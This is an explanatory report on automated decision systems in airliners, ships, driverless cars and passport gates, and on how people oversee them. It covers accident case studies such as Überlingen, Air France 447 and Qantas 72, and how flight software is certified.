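# Automated decision systems in aviation, shipping, driving and passport face recognition: what is in use and how people oversee it

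## What does it mean for a machine to decide and a person to oversee it?

An automated decision system is a machine that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on it without a person choosing each action. Aircraft and ships have had autopilots for about a century. Driverless taxis and gates that compare a traveller's face with a passport photograph came into use this century. In all four cases people remain responsible for the result, and the work they do to keep the machine safe is called human oversight.

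Saying that a machine "decides" does not imply that it has a mind. In this sense, a thermostat decides whether to switch the heating on or off by comparing the measured temperature with a set one. Overseeing an airliner or a driverless car is harder than overseeing a thermostat, partly because a single decision involves several jobs, and the person may do only some of them.

### The four steps of a decision

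The usual way to divide a decision into steps comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with equipment. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides it into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and carrying out the choice. Designers can automate each step to a different degree. At the choosing step, for instance, a computer might list the options, recommend one, act on its recommendation unless a person objects in time, or act without telling anyone.

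When an ordinary merchant ship is on course to collide with another, equipment provides the information and carries out the turn, but a person decides what turn to make. Radar detects the other vessel, and a computer uses successive echoes to calculate how close the two will pass and when. The officer of the watch then chooses the turn and sets a new heading, and the autopilot moves the rudder to bring the ship onto it.

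Shipping regulators have since adopted the same division. The International Maritime Organization's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, a non-mandatory 2026 code for ships that can operate to some degree without human interaction, defines a "control action" as "the acquisition of information, analysis of information, decision-making, or implementation of actions". Because the definition uses "or", software that only analyses radar echoes performs a control action, even if a human officer does everything else. The code also allows a shipowner to automate voyage planning, situational awareness, collision avoidance or route-keeping separately. If software draws up the voyage plan, the master must still approve it.

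Driving can be divided in much the same way. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the EU law on approving driverless vehicles, lists detecting and classifying objects, planning manoeuvres, and controlling steering and speed among other subtasks of driving. The 2022 wording put steering and braking corrections on a scale of milliseconds, and lane choice and overtaking on a scale of seconds. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) dropped those time scales and describes the functions by what they do, but it is still physically impossible for a person to approve braking corrections one at a time.

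Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a fellow researcher, agreed that models like the four-step model may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, where predictions and observations often disagree. The four steps are therefore better used to describe who does what than to predict how well the person will do it. Parasuraman and colleagues themselves warned that automation changes human work rather than merely replacing it.

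### Written rules and learned components

In rule-based automation, engineers wrote the behaviour down. A basic ship's autopilot takes the difference between the heading the officer set and the heading the compass gives, and turns the rudder in proportion, less a correction for how fast the ship is already swinging:

rudder angle = K₁ × heading error − K₂ × rate of turn

The two constants depend on the ship, and real autopilots add a term for steady wind or current. An engineer can read this rule, calculate its output for any input, and look for inputs that give a bad answer.

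A learned component is software whose behaviour developers fitted to data. No engineer has written a good rule for recognising pedestrians, so developers train a neural network, which is in effect a very long formula with many adjustable numbers. Training adjusts the numbers until the network's outputs match the labels on a large collection of images. The trained network can far outperform any handwritten rule, but nobody can tell from its numbers what it will output for an image unlike those in the collection.

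Airliner flight control and ship autopilots consist mostly of written rules, although some newer camera systems that help with a ship's lookout use learned image recognition. Driverless cars use learned perception, and some developers also train the software that plans manoeuvres. Passport gates match faces with a trained network, which converts the photograph stored in the passport and the one the gate has just taken into two lists of numbers. The software then computes how similar the lists are and applies a simple rule, opening the gate if the similarity score passes a threshold that people have set.

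In most of these machines, therefore, some of the four steps are learned and others are not, so it is more useful to ask which steps are learned than whether the machine uses AI. The answer affects what an inspector can usefully check. A presentation listed on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, proposes regulating how companies handle data, develop and validate models, control changes and monitor results, instead of setting technical requirements for the AI in vehicles. This is only a proposal, but it would let an inspector who can't read a learned rule examine how the company arrived at it.

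### Oversight before, during and after

Human oversight takes three forms. Approval before use covers the tests, analysis and certification that a system must pass before it enters service. In live supervision, a person oversees the system while it is acting and can intervene. Review after events includes the incident reports, investigations, recalls and audits that follow a failure or a period of use.

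Regulators can trade these off against each other. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted what UN News described as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One of the texts became UN Regulation No. 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Before approval, a manufacturer must show that it runs an audited safety management system and that its test environments, including virtual ones, are credible. After approval, it must keep monitoring and reporting how its vehicles perform, and each vehicle must store safety-relevant data for investigators. In March, while the rules were still in draft, a co-chair of the group working on them told the forum that they rely more on safety management, in-service reporting and the safety case than on strict pass/fail tests (meeting record, GlobalAutoRegs). A safety case is a structured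 argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. This approach depends a good deal on review after events and on manufacturers reporting honestly.

The standard for approval is usually human performance. The UN rules require driving at least as good as a competent human driver's, and the International Maritime Organization asks for the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship". The usefulness of this standard depends on the quality of the available data on how safely people do the job.

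Live supervision is different in kind from other forms of oversight because it depends on what one person notices and does at a particular moment. How effective it can be depends first on the position that person holds.

In the strictest form of oversight, a person approves each action before the machine carries it out, which works only for decisions that can wait. A ship's master does this when signing off a voyage plan, as does an operator aboard a stationary European driverless vehicle when confirming a manoeuvre the system has proposed.

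More often the person watches and can step in. Airline pilots do this during cruise, with the autopilot engaged and the controls in reach. The machine does not wait for approval, so its action goes ahead if the pilot does nothing. An observer can't tell from the pilot's inaction whether the pilot agreed or didn't notice.

A person on call may be doing something else until the machine issues a takeover request, which requires them to resume control within a stated time. The notice must be long enough for them to understand the situation starting from almost no knowledge of it. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into levels by the roles of the user, the automation and the rest of the vehicle.

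Sometimes a person handles only the cases the machine rejects, as when a border officer deals with travellers whose faces the gate failed to match. If the officer has no other duty, they can catch wrong rejections but not wrong acceptances, because they never see the people the gate let through.

One person can move through several of these positions in a single shift. The power to intervene also varies. Under the European Commission's rules, a remote operator may tell a driverless vehicle to stop but may not drive it. The International Maritime Organization accepts that software may supervise other software, but insists that every ship have a human master who is responsible for it and has the means to intervene, however automated the ship is.

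### Design limits, safe states and two kinds of testing

Each of these systems works only under the conditions (place, weather, speed, traffic) that its designers built it for, which are called its operational design domain. Automated valet parking, in which an empty car parks itself, has a very narrow domain. EU law caps the car's speed at 30 km/h, and in normal use the feature can switch on and off only in a parking space or a designated handover area.

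The International Maritime Organization includes internal events, such as the failure of a component, in its definition of a system's domain. A ship's system can therefore reach the edge of its domain in calm weather on a familiar route because something has broken. The organization also expects each automated system to detect whether it is still inside its domain. This is hard because the instrument that measures the conditions may itself have failed.

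When a system cannot continue, it needs to enter a fallback state, which is the safest state it can reach by itself. For cars, the European Commission calls this the "minimal risk condition" and defines it as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. A draft of the UN regulation in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) uses the term "mitigated risk condition" instead. A ship's fallback state need not be a stop, and a ship may have several fallback states available.

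Conditions can usually worsen somewhat before reaching that point. A car can slow down in heavy rain and carry on. A ship can also continue with one system outside its domain, as long as the ship as a whole stays within its stated capabilities and limits.

Engineers test these systems through verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks whether it works in real use. Suppose a specification requires a car's camera system to detect a pedestrian at 60 metres in daylight. To verify the system, engineers put a dummy at 60 metres in daylight and check whether the system detects it. To validate it, they have to find out whether that requirement is adequate for real driving. They may find that it isn't, for example because the system misses pedestrians on a winter afternoon when the sun shines straight into the lens.

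EU law makes a related distinction between functional and operational safety. Functional safety, as the European Commission uses the term, concerns hazards from malfunctions. Operational safety includes hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as an object the system missed, or fog, rain, shadow and sunlight. A vehicle can pass every verification test and still be dangerous because of these hazards. Learned components make the problem worse because nobody can completely specify what a pedestrian looks like, so more depends on validation. Simulation helps, but it covers only the conditions that somebody thought to include. The International Maritime Organization allows simulated tests for autonomous ships, but not as a replacement for full-scale tests.

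### One blocked sensor, four machines

The same fault shows how differently these ideas work out in practice. Suppose that something covers a sensor.

On an airliner, ice can block the pitot tubes, the forward-facing probes used to measure airspeed. The computer calculates speed from the difference between the pressure of the oncoming air and that of the still air around the aircraft. If ice seals both a tube's opening and its drain hole, the trapped pressure stays constant while the outside pressure falls in a climb, so the indicated speed rises although the aircraft has not accelerated. Airliners carry several probes so that computers can compare them and discard the odd one out, but that fails when ice blocks two or three at once. On many types the autopilot then disconnects without advance warning, and the pilots have seconds to steady the aircraft, usually by setting a nose angle and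 engine power that they know to be safe. The pilots are the fallback for this fault. Because an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, they must keep it flying steadily and then land it.

If salt covers a camera on an autonomous ship, radar may well be enough for the ship to continue, in what the International Maritime Organization calls a degraded state. The crew or remote operator must get "ample time" to understand the situation and take over, but the organization does not specify how many seconds that is. The time available is roughly the distance to a hazard divided by the closing speed. Two ships meeting head-on at 15 knots each would close a gap of six nautical miles in twelve minutes. In a harbour approach, with half a mile between them, they would have one minute. If the remaining sensors are not good enough, the ship goes to a fallback state that its designers chose in advance, perhaps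 holding position or anchoring. Neither is safe everywhere, because a ship stopped in a busy channel is itself a hazard.

The same division gives far smaller numbers for a car. At 50 km/h, a stationary obstacle 40 metres ahead is just under three seconds away. Mud on a sensor can hide the obstacle, so the system has to detect the mud first. If the car drives itself but can ask a person to take over, SAE International's *J3016* (2016), an earlier edition of its standard, has the system continue driving for "at least several seconds" after the request. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 140 metres in five seconds. If the person does not respond, the UN rules require the vehicle to bring itself to a safe state, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vendor AUTOCRYPT. A car with no driver has nobody to take over, so it must stop by itself. Under the European Commission's rules, a remote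 operator may then ask it to move to a better spot nearby at no more than 6 km/h.

If the camera lens at a passport gate is smeared, the photograph comes out blurred, the similarity score tends to drop below the threshold, and the gate stays shut. This is already the safe stop, because an officer can spend five minutes checking the traveller's passport without putting anyone in danger, although the queue gets longer. The fault may go unnoticed for a while because its only effect is a rise in rejections, which staff can easily attribute to the travellers.

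## How does an airliner fly itself, and what is left to the pilots?

Airline pilots usually fly by hand for takeoff, the first minutes of the climb and the last minutes before touchdown. For the rest of the flight, they set the automation and watch it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimates that crews use automation for 90 percent of flight time, according to *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use*, a January 2016 audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General. This rough figure covers automation in general, so the share flown on autopilot alone may be lower. The audit also found that airline pilots now spend most of their time monitoring the flight deck systems.

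### The route, the autopilot and its modes

Before departure, the pilots load a route into the flight management computer as a series of waypoints, along with the aircraft's weight and the forecast winds. The computer uses these to work out a three-dimensional path, including where to start the descent so that the aircraft reaches the airport at the right height. In flight, it compares the aircraft's position with this path and sends targets to the autopilot.

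The autopilot follows those targets by feedback, as a ship's autopilot does, but with one loop inside another. If the aircraft is 200 feet too low, the outer loop turns the height error into a target rate of climb, which shrinks as the gap closes. The next loop compares that target with the actual rate of climb and sets a target nose angle. The innermost loop moves the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail, until the nose reaches that angle. Climbing slows the aircraft, so a separate system, the autothrottle, compares the actual speed with a target speed and adds power. The DOT Office of Inspector General noted that modern autothrottles can control power from takeoff to touchdown.

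The French accident investigation bureau BEA's 2012 final report on the loss of Air France flight 447 describes how the Airbus A330 flies itself. Either of two computers can run the autopilot and the autothrottle. The computers also drive the flight director, a pair of crossbars on the pilot's screen that show the guidance the autopilot uses, so that a pilot can follow it when flying by hand. Each computer compares three independent sources of air data and needs at least two that it classes as valid. If neither has two valid sources, the crossbars vanish, the autopilot disconnects with a loud alarm, and the engines stay at their last power setting until a pilot takes over the thrust.

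Pilots choose the targets by selecting modes on a panel below the windscreen. In one mode the aircraft follows the stored route, and in another it holds a heading the pilot has set, such as one requested by a controller. One pilot flies, which includes managing the autopilot, and the other monitors. Both are supposed to check the active modes, shown in a strip at the top of their screens, because some modes change automatically, for instance when the aircraft reaches its set altitude.

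A pilot who misses such a change may suffer mode confusion, a false belief about what the automation is set to do. On the A330, one push-button switches the vertical target between a rate of climb or descent and an angle. A pilot who has the wrong one in mind will get a descent they did not intend. The operating instructions that BEA quoted therefore required crews to check the modes, but treated monitoring of basic readings such as speed and altitude as the only guarantee of the flight path. Crews were to disconnect the automation if it did something unexpected that they couldn't explain at once.

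### Limits on what the pilot can command

An A330 pilot still flies through computers after disconnecting the autopilot. The aircraft is fly-by-wire, meaning the pilot's sidestick sends electrical signals to flight control computers, which calculate how far to move each control surface. The A330 has three primary flight control computers and two secondary ones. Engineers call the rule that converts stick movements into surface movements a control law.

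In normal law, pulling the stick back commands a load factor, which is how hard the aircraft curves upwards, measured in multiples of gravity. Moving the stick sideways commands a rate of roll. The computers also provide envelope protection, which limits the nose angle, bank, load factor, speed and angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). If the angle of attack grows too large, the airflow separates from the top of the wing and much of the lift disappears, which is called a stall. In normal law, the aircraft will not stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back.

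This protection depends on accurate measurements. For airspeed, the primary computers normally use the median of three values, or the average of two if they have discarded an outlier. If those two then disagree, the computers reject both and switch to alternate law, in which the stick still commands a load factor but a stall warning replaces the stall protection. They also switch if the airspeed they are using drops by more than 30 knots in one second. In direct law, the stick directly positions the control surfaces and all the protections are lost.

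Giving up the protection makes sense, because a computer that tries to prevent stalls using false data might push the nose down needlessly. But pilots then lose the protection just when they also have a fault to deal with.

### Landing by autopilot

An airliner can also land itself on a suitably equipped runway. One radio beam from the ground marks the runway's centreline and another marks the descent path, and the autopilot corrects any deviation from either. Close to the ground, a radio altimeter measures the exact height above the surface. At around 50 feet, the autopilot starts to raise the nose to soften the touchdown while the autothrottle closes the throttles.

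A fault at that height leaves a pilot almost no time to react, so manufacturers duplicate the equipment. If a "fail-passive" system detects a fault, it disconnects without pushing the aircraft off its path, and a pilot has to finish the landing or climb away. A "fail-operational" system has enough independent channels to isolate a faulty one and land the aircraft with the rest. Regulators allow aircraft with fail-operational systems to land in fog so thick that the pilots see very little of the runway before they touch down.

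The pilots still choose the runway, arm the approach, lower the flaps and wheels, confirm that the channels are working and decide whether to continue or go around. In good weather they usually land by hand.

### Why pilots obey a collision warning over a controller

In most situations a pilot is free to overrule the automation. Collision avoidance is the main exception.

Air traffic controllers are responsible for keeping aircraft apart. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a last resort that works independently of them. A unit on each aircraft queries the transponders of others nearby and uses the replies to estimate how soon they will reach their closest point. It first issues a traffic advisory, which alerts the crew. If the danger persists, it issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction such as to climb or descend. When both aircraft have TCAS, the units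 coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

A mid-air collision near Überlingen in southern Germany on the night of 1 July 2002 settled the question of priority. A Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 carrying 69 people were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet, both under the control of Zurich. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German investigation agency BFU, describes a controller working alone at two workstations while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had removed the visual conflict alert from his radar screens and shut down his main telephone lines. A controller in Karlsruhe got an alert about the two aircraft just over two minutes before the collision but couldn't reach him by phone.

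Both crews received a traffic advisory 50 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, the Zurich controller noticed the conflict and began telling the Tupolev's crew to descend. As he finished, with 36 seconds left, TCAS instructed the Boeing's crew to descend and the Tupolev's crew to climb. The Tupolev's pilots had already started descending. A copilot with no assigned role on that flight pointed out the instruction to climb, and the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction. Both aircraft kept descending and collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people aboard.

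The controller did not know about either resolution advisory. The Boeing's crew reported their descent 13 seconds before the impact, but he was dealing with a third aircraft and missed the call. BFU concluded that his late instruction would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The aircraft would also have moved apart if both crews had followed TCAS. They collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

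The argument for obeying TCAS without exercising judgement is that whether one aircraft can safely descend depends on what the other is about to do, and only TCAS coordinates both. BFU accepted that the final decision should in principle belong to the pilot, but argued that a pilot "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". The rules in force in 2002 were much less clear. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against a resolution advisory, but it also described air traffic control as the basic means of avoiding collisions.

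The European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol gives resolution advisories precedence over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. Crews have since failed to follow this rule. In June 2011, the pilots of a business jet in Swiss airspace obeyed a controller's instruction to descend, contrary to a collision warning. FlightGlobal reported that Swiss investigators found a high risk of collision with an Airbus A319.

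TCAS chooses its advice using rules and thresholds that engineers wrote by hand. For its successor, ACAS X, engineers instead wrote down a model of how aircraft move and a list of costs, and a computer calculated the best advice in advance. The calculation solves an equation of this form:

J(s) = minimum over a of [ C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × J(s′) ]

Here s is a situation, defined by the height difference, both aircraft's vertical speeds, the time until they would meet and any advisory already given. The letter a is a possible advisory, including none. C is the immediate cost, which is very large for a collision and small for an alert or a change of advice. P is the probability that situation s will turn into s′ a moment later, and J is the total expected cost from then on. The computer works backwards from the moment of closest approach and stores the cost of every advisory in every situation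 in a large table. In flight, the unit looks up the entries that fit its uncertain measurements, weights them by probability and issues the advisory with the lowest expected cost.

The table falls between written rules and learned components, because its entries are calculated from a stated model rather than written by hand or learned from labelled examples. An engineer can look up any entry, but there are far too many to read through. The pilot has the same duty to follow the advice as with TCAS.

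### Two A330s with bad data

False sensor data reached the computers of two A330s in cruise. On Air France 447 the computers handed control to the pilots, and on Qantas 72 they acted on the data.

Air France 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet on the night of 31 May to 1 June 2009. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes and lowered the pressure they measured, so the indicated speed fell. On the left-hand display it dropped from about 275 knots to 60. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the autothrottle, and the flight controls went into alternate law.

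The pilot flying made large roll inputs and pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds. BEA recorded that the left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds. The nose had been at about 2.5 degrees before the fault, and holding it near there with cruise power would very probably have kept the aircraft flying safely. Instead, the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. The stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds while the pilot kept pulling back.

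The captain returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection. By then the angle of attack was passing 40 degrees and the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. The speed readings became invalid, and the stall warning stopped. When the pilot later pushed the nose down, which was the correct action, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard.

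BEA found that the crew never connected the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it and never recognised the stall. It attributed the pilot's excessive inputs to startle and "the emotional shock at the autopilot disconnection", in a passage quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation. The flight director may have made things worse. Its crossbars reappear automatically once two data sources agree, and the pilot may have followed their nose-up commands, according to the trade publication AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012). This part of the explanation is less certain than the rest because the flight recorder did not store the position of the crossbars and investigators had to reconstruct it.

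On 7 October 2008, Qantas 72 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began sending brief false values. The autopilot disconnected within two seconds and the captain took over. Two minutes later, the flight control computers pitched the nose down so hard that almost everyone who wasn't strapped in hit the ceiling.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) traced this to how the computers handled angle-of-attack readings. They normally averaged the values from two of the three sensors. If either value suddenly differed from the others, the computers ignored it and used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for a single spike, but the computers could accept a second spike as genuine if it came 1.2 seconds after the first. They then reacted as if the aircraft were close to a stall.

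The captain immediately pulled back on the stick, but the aircraft took about two seconds to respond. It lost 690 feet before he recovered from the pitch-down. A second, milder one followed less than three minutes later. The accident injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts unfastened.

False stall and overspeed warnings sounded for the rest of the flight. The captain compared his fluctuating instruments with the first officer's and the standby instruments. He then flew by hand using the standby instruments and landed at Learmonth 50 minutes after the first upset. The ATSB called the crew's response timely and appropriate. The ATSB never established what had triggered the spikes.

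The two crews' situations were too different to conclude that one crew was good and the other bad. The Qantas crew could see outside, had two sound sets of instruments and were flying an aircraft that behaved normally between the upsets. The Air France copilots were in turbulence at night and had lost their airspeed indications.

The accidents illustrate two opposite design problems. Computers that reject doubtful data too readily will more often leave surprised pilots flying without automatic protections, while computers that accept it too readily may respond to an emergency that doesn't exist. The latter also happened in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which belong in the discussion of how flight software is approved. Better design can sometimes reduce one risk without increasing the other. ATSB (2011) recorded that after Qantas 72, Airbus changed its software so that bad data from any one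 unit would not affect the angle-of-attack calculation.

### Landing when no pilot can

A pilot has to set up the automatic landing system on an airliner. Garmin, an American avionics company, sells an emergency system for smaller aircraft, called Garmin Autoland, which works without a pilot setting it up. It takes control, chooses an airport, tells air traffic control about the emergency and lands the aircraft.

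Garmin Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when it landed a Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop, at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. Garmin confirmed the activation and the successful landing (Thurber, 2025, *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation*). The aircraft dated from 1984, and a workshop had installed the system in February 2025, according to King Air Magazine.

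Later accounts agree that the King Air had two pilots aboard and that both were conscious. AVweb's early report, *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation*, wrongly described a pilot who could no longer fly. The aircraft lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet and Autoland activated automatically. The pilots put on oxygen masks and chose to leave it engaged, according to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*. FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test* explained that they preferred to monitor it because the flying conditions were complex. The FAA's statement, quoted in ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025), mentioned only the activation and a loss of communication with air traffic control.

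The flight is good evidence that the system can bring an aircraft down from cruise and land it, but weaker evidence that it can do so when nobody aboard can fly, because two pilots were watching and could have taken over.

### One pilot in the cruise

If automation flies most of the journey, airlines may not need two pilots in the cockpit for the whole flight. EU rules require two pilots on commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats and on all turbojets. Manufacturers have proposed extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), in which one pilot flies during the cruise while the other sleeps. Long-haul flights now carry extra pilots so that the crew can take turns resting, and eMCO would reduce the number needed. In full single-pilot operations, only one pilot would be in the cockpit from takeoff to landing.

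The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of both ideas, *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), which drew on literature reviews, industry interviews, a large survey and two simulator experiments. Manufacturers argued, according to the report, that cockpits are already highly automated and that new systems and procedures can make up for the absent pilot. EASA's test was a level of safety equivalent to that of two pilots.

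One pilot may already take a "controlled rest" of up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up properly before taking control. The proposed eMCO periods would be longer, at 120 to 150 minutes, and the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, expects the resting pilot to be outside the cockpit.

Waking that pilot in an emergency is the hard part. Earlier research that Rutten and colleagues reviewed suggests allowing up to 35 minutes for grogginess to wear off after sleep. Their own experiment detected no effect of grogginess on performance, but it had few participants. Crews did report difficulty working as a team again after an interrupted rest. In the other experiment, most participants struggled to wait out the set recovery period, and several thought a fixed wait was unrealistic when something had gone wrong.

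The earlier accidents give a sense of the time available. On Qantas 72, the first officer was on a break when the trouble began, and a second officer had taken his seat. The first officer got back more than five minutes after the crew first called for him, when both upsets were over. Air France 447 hit the sea in less time. At Überlingen, the Boeing's copilot had just left for the lavatory. The captain correctly began the descent on his own, but the crew took 23 seconds to report it, partly because the radio frequency was busy. None of these aircraft had the systems that manufacturers propose for eMCO, so these accidents can't show how a redesigned cockpit would perform.

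The study concluded that, with current cockpits as the reference, equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated", according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025). It did not conclude that eMCO is unsafe. Manufacturers were responsible for proving equivalent safety and had not yet done so. Rutten and colleagues noted repeatedly that manufacturers had not supplied details of the systems meant to support the crew, which made it impossible to estimate how well those systems would work.

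Pilots' unions oppose the idea on broader grounds. The European Cockpit Association argued that eMCO removes a highly qualified safety professional from the flight deck to stretch the limits on flying time, and that the industry sees it as a step towards single-pilot flights. FLYER reported that the association welcomed the study's finding, saying it "could not be clearer". In a statement in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, pilots acknowledged that this was "not a final verdict".

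EASA paused its work on rules for single-pilot operations in June 2025. Before it reconsiders, it wants cockpits that can manage workload, monitor the pilot's health, detect security threats and provide autonomous safety backups, according to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*. AFM.aero's *European Regulator Halts Single Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025) reported in July that Airbus was expected to continue its research.

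## How is flight software approved, and where has approval failed?

Manufacturers have to prove that an airliner is safe before it carries passengers. Each new model needs a type certificate, a regulator's approval of the design, which the FAA issues in the United States and EASA in the European Union. The software is part of that design, but evidence of safety is much harder to produce for software than for a wing or an engine.

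### How bad would the failure be?

Engineers start by listing what each system on the aircraft does and working out what would happen if it stopped or did the wrong thing. They then put each failure into one of five classes according to its consequences. The class determines how rare the failure must be and how carefully the manufacturer must develop any software that could cause it.

| Class | Typical consequence | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Software level |
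|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | None for safety | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |

Regulators call the last of these probabilities "extremely improbable". EASA's guidance on the rule sets out the rough calculation behind it. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft system failures caused roughly a tenth of those, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators then assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and allowed each one a hundredth of that rate.

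This standard is strict. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they fly 90 million hours in all, and a failure with a probability of one in a billion per hour has about a 9 percent chance of happening even once. A separate rule prohibits any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely.

Engineers can measure how often a pump or a valve wears out and combine the rates of several parts. Software doesn't wear out, but a fault in it is present in every copy from the day of delivery and causes trouble whenever certain inputs occur. Regulators therefore ask how the manufacturer developed the software rather than asking for a measured failure rate.

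### What the strictest software level requires

Developers usually seek approval for flight software by following DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA published in 2011 and that both the FAA and EASA accept. It contains 71 objectives for Level A software, whose failure could be catastrophic, and 26 for the less critical Level D.

Much of the work concerns traceability. Developers write down what the software must do, break this into detailed requirements, and write code for each one. An inspector must be able to trace any requirement to its code and tests, and any piece of code to the requirement that justifies it. Code without a requirement is suspect because nobody has said what it should do. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes this documentation as the foundation of aviation software certification. Engineers also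 test with invalid inputs and degraded sensor data, because software that works with good data may behave unexpectedly with bad data.

Developers then measure how much of the code their tests have run. At Level C, the tests must run every statement. Level A adds a stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage, which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Suppose a program sounds a stall warning if the angle of attack is too high and the aircraft is airborne, or if a mechanic presses a test button. These three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough. In the first, the angle is too high, the aircraft is airborne and the button is released, so the warning should sound. The second test changes only the angle, to normal, and the warning should be silent. The third repeats the first with the aircraft on the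 ground, and the warning should again be silent. The fourth repeats the third with the button pressed, and the warning should sound.

The developers write the tests from the requirements, then check which code the tests reached. Any code the tests missed points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there. At Level A, someone other than the author must do many of these checks, because people tend to overlook their own mistakes.

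Most of this is verification, which checks software against its requirements, so it is less good at finding requirements that are wrong. On Qantas 72, for instance, the weakness was in the algorithm's design, so code that implemented it perfectly would have behaved the same way.

### Why testing can't reach one in a billion

It might seem simpler to run the software for a long time and count the failures. The trouble is how long that takes.

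If software fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing no failures in T hours is:

P(no failures) = e^(−λT)

To claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below λ, the test must be long enough that software failing at rate λ would have passed it only 5 percent of the time. Setting e^(−λT) to 0.05 gives:

T = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

For a rate of one in a billion, T is about 3 billion hours, or some 340,000 years. Even 10,000 aircraft flying day and night would need 34 years. These figures assume no failures, and a single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. If the developers then fix the fault, strictly speaking they should start again, because the software is new.

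Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also considered statistical models that predict reliability from how failures become rarer as developers fix bugs. These models have the same problem, because the bugs that matter at this level of reliability appear too rarely to observe.

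Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), using Bayesian statistics. Suppose someone knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t hours without failing. Under their assumptions, the probability that it will run for another s hours is:

t / (t + s)

A thousand hours without a failure therefore give only an even chance of a thousand more. To be 99 percent sure of the next thousand, the person would need 99,000 hours without a failure. Other evidence, such as a careful development process or a mathematical proof about part of the code, can justify more confidence. Littlewood and Strigini accepted this, but doubted that anyone could convert such evidence into a figure anywhere near one in a billion.

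Nobody has shown by measurement that Level A software is reliable enough for its job. The evidence for DO-178C is indirect. The standard requires developers to look for mistakes in many ways, and airliners built under it and its predecessors have a very good safety record. This is respectable evidence, but only for the kind of software used in those airliners, which matters when developers want to use a different kind.

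### Two computers with the same fault

Another possible way round the problem is to install two computers, neither of which has to be extraordinarily reliable. If each fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, the probability that both will fail in the same hour is:

1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 billion

This is ten times better than the target. But now suppose that 1 percent of failures have a cause that strikes both computers at once, such as a power surge or a shared bug. The probability of a double failure is then roughly:

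1/100 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 million

The shared causes have made the pair of computers a thousand times more likely to fail. Adding a third computer would hardly help, because the same causes would affect it too. To get back to one in a billion, the designers would have to reduce the shared causes to one failure in 10,000 and show that they had done so, but such failures are again too rare to measure.

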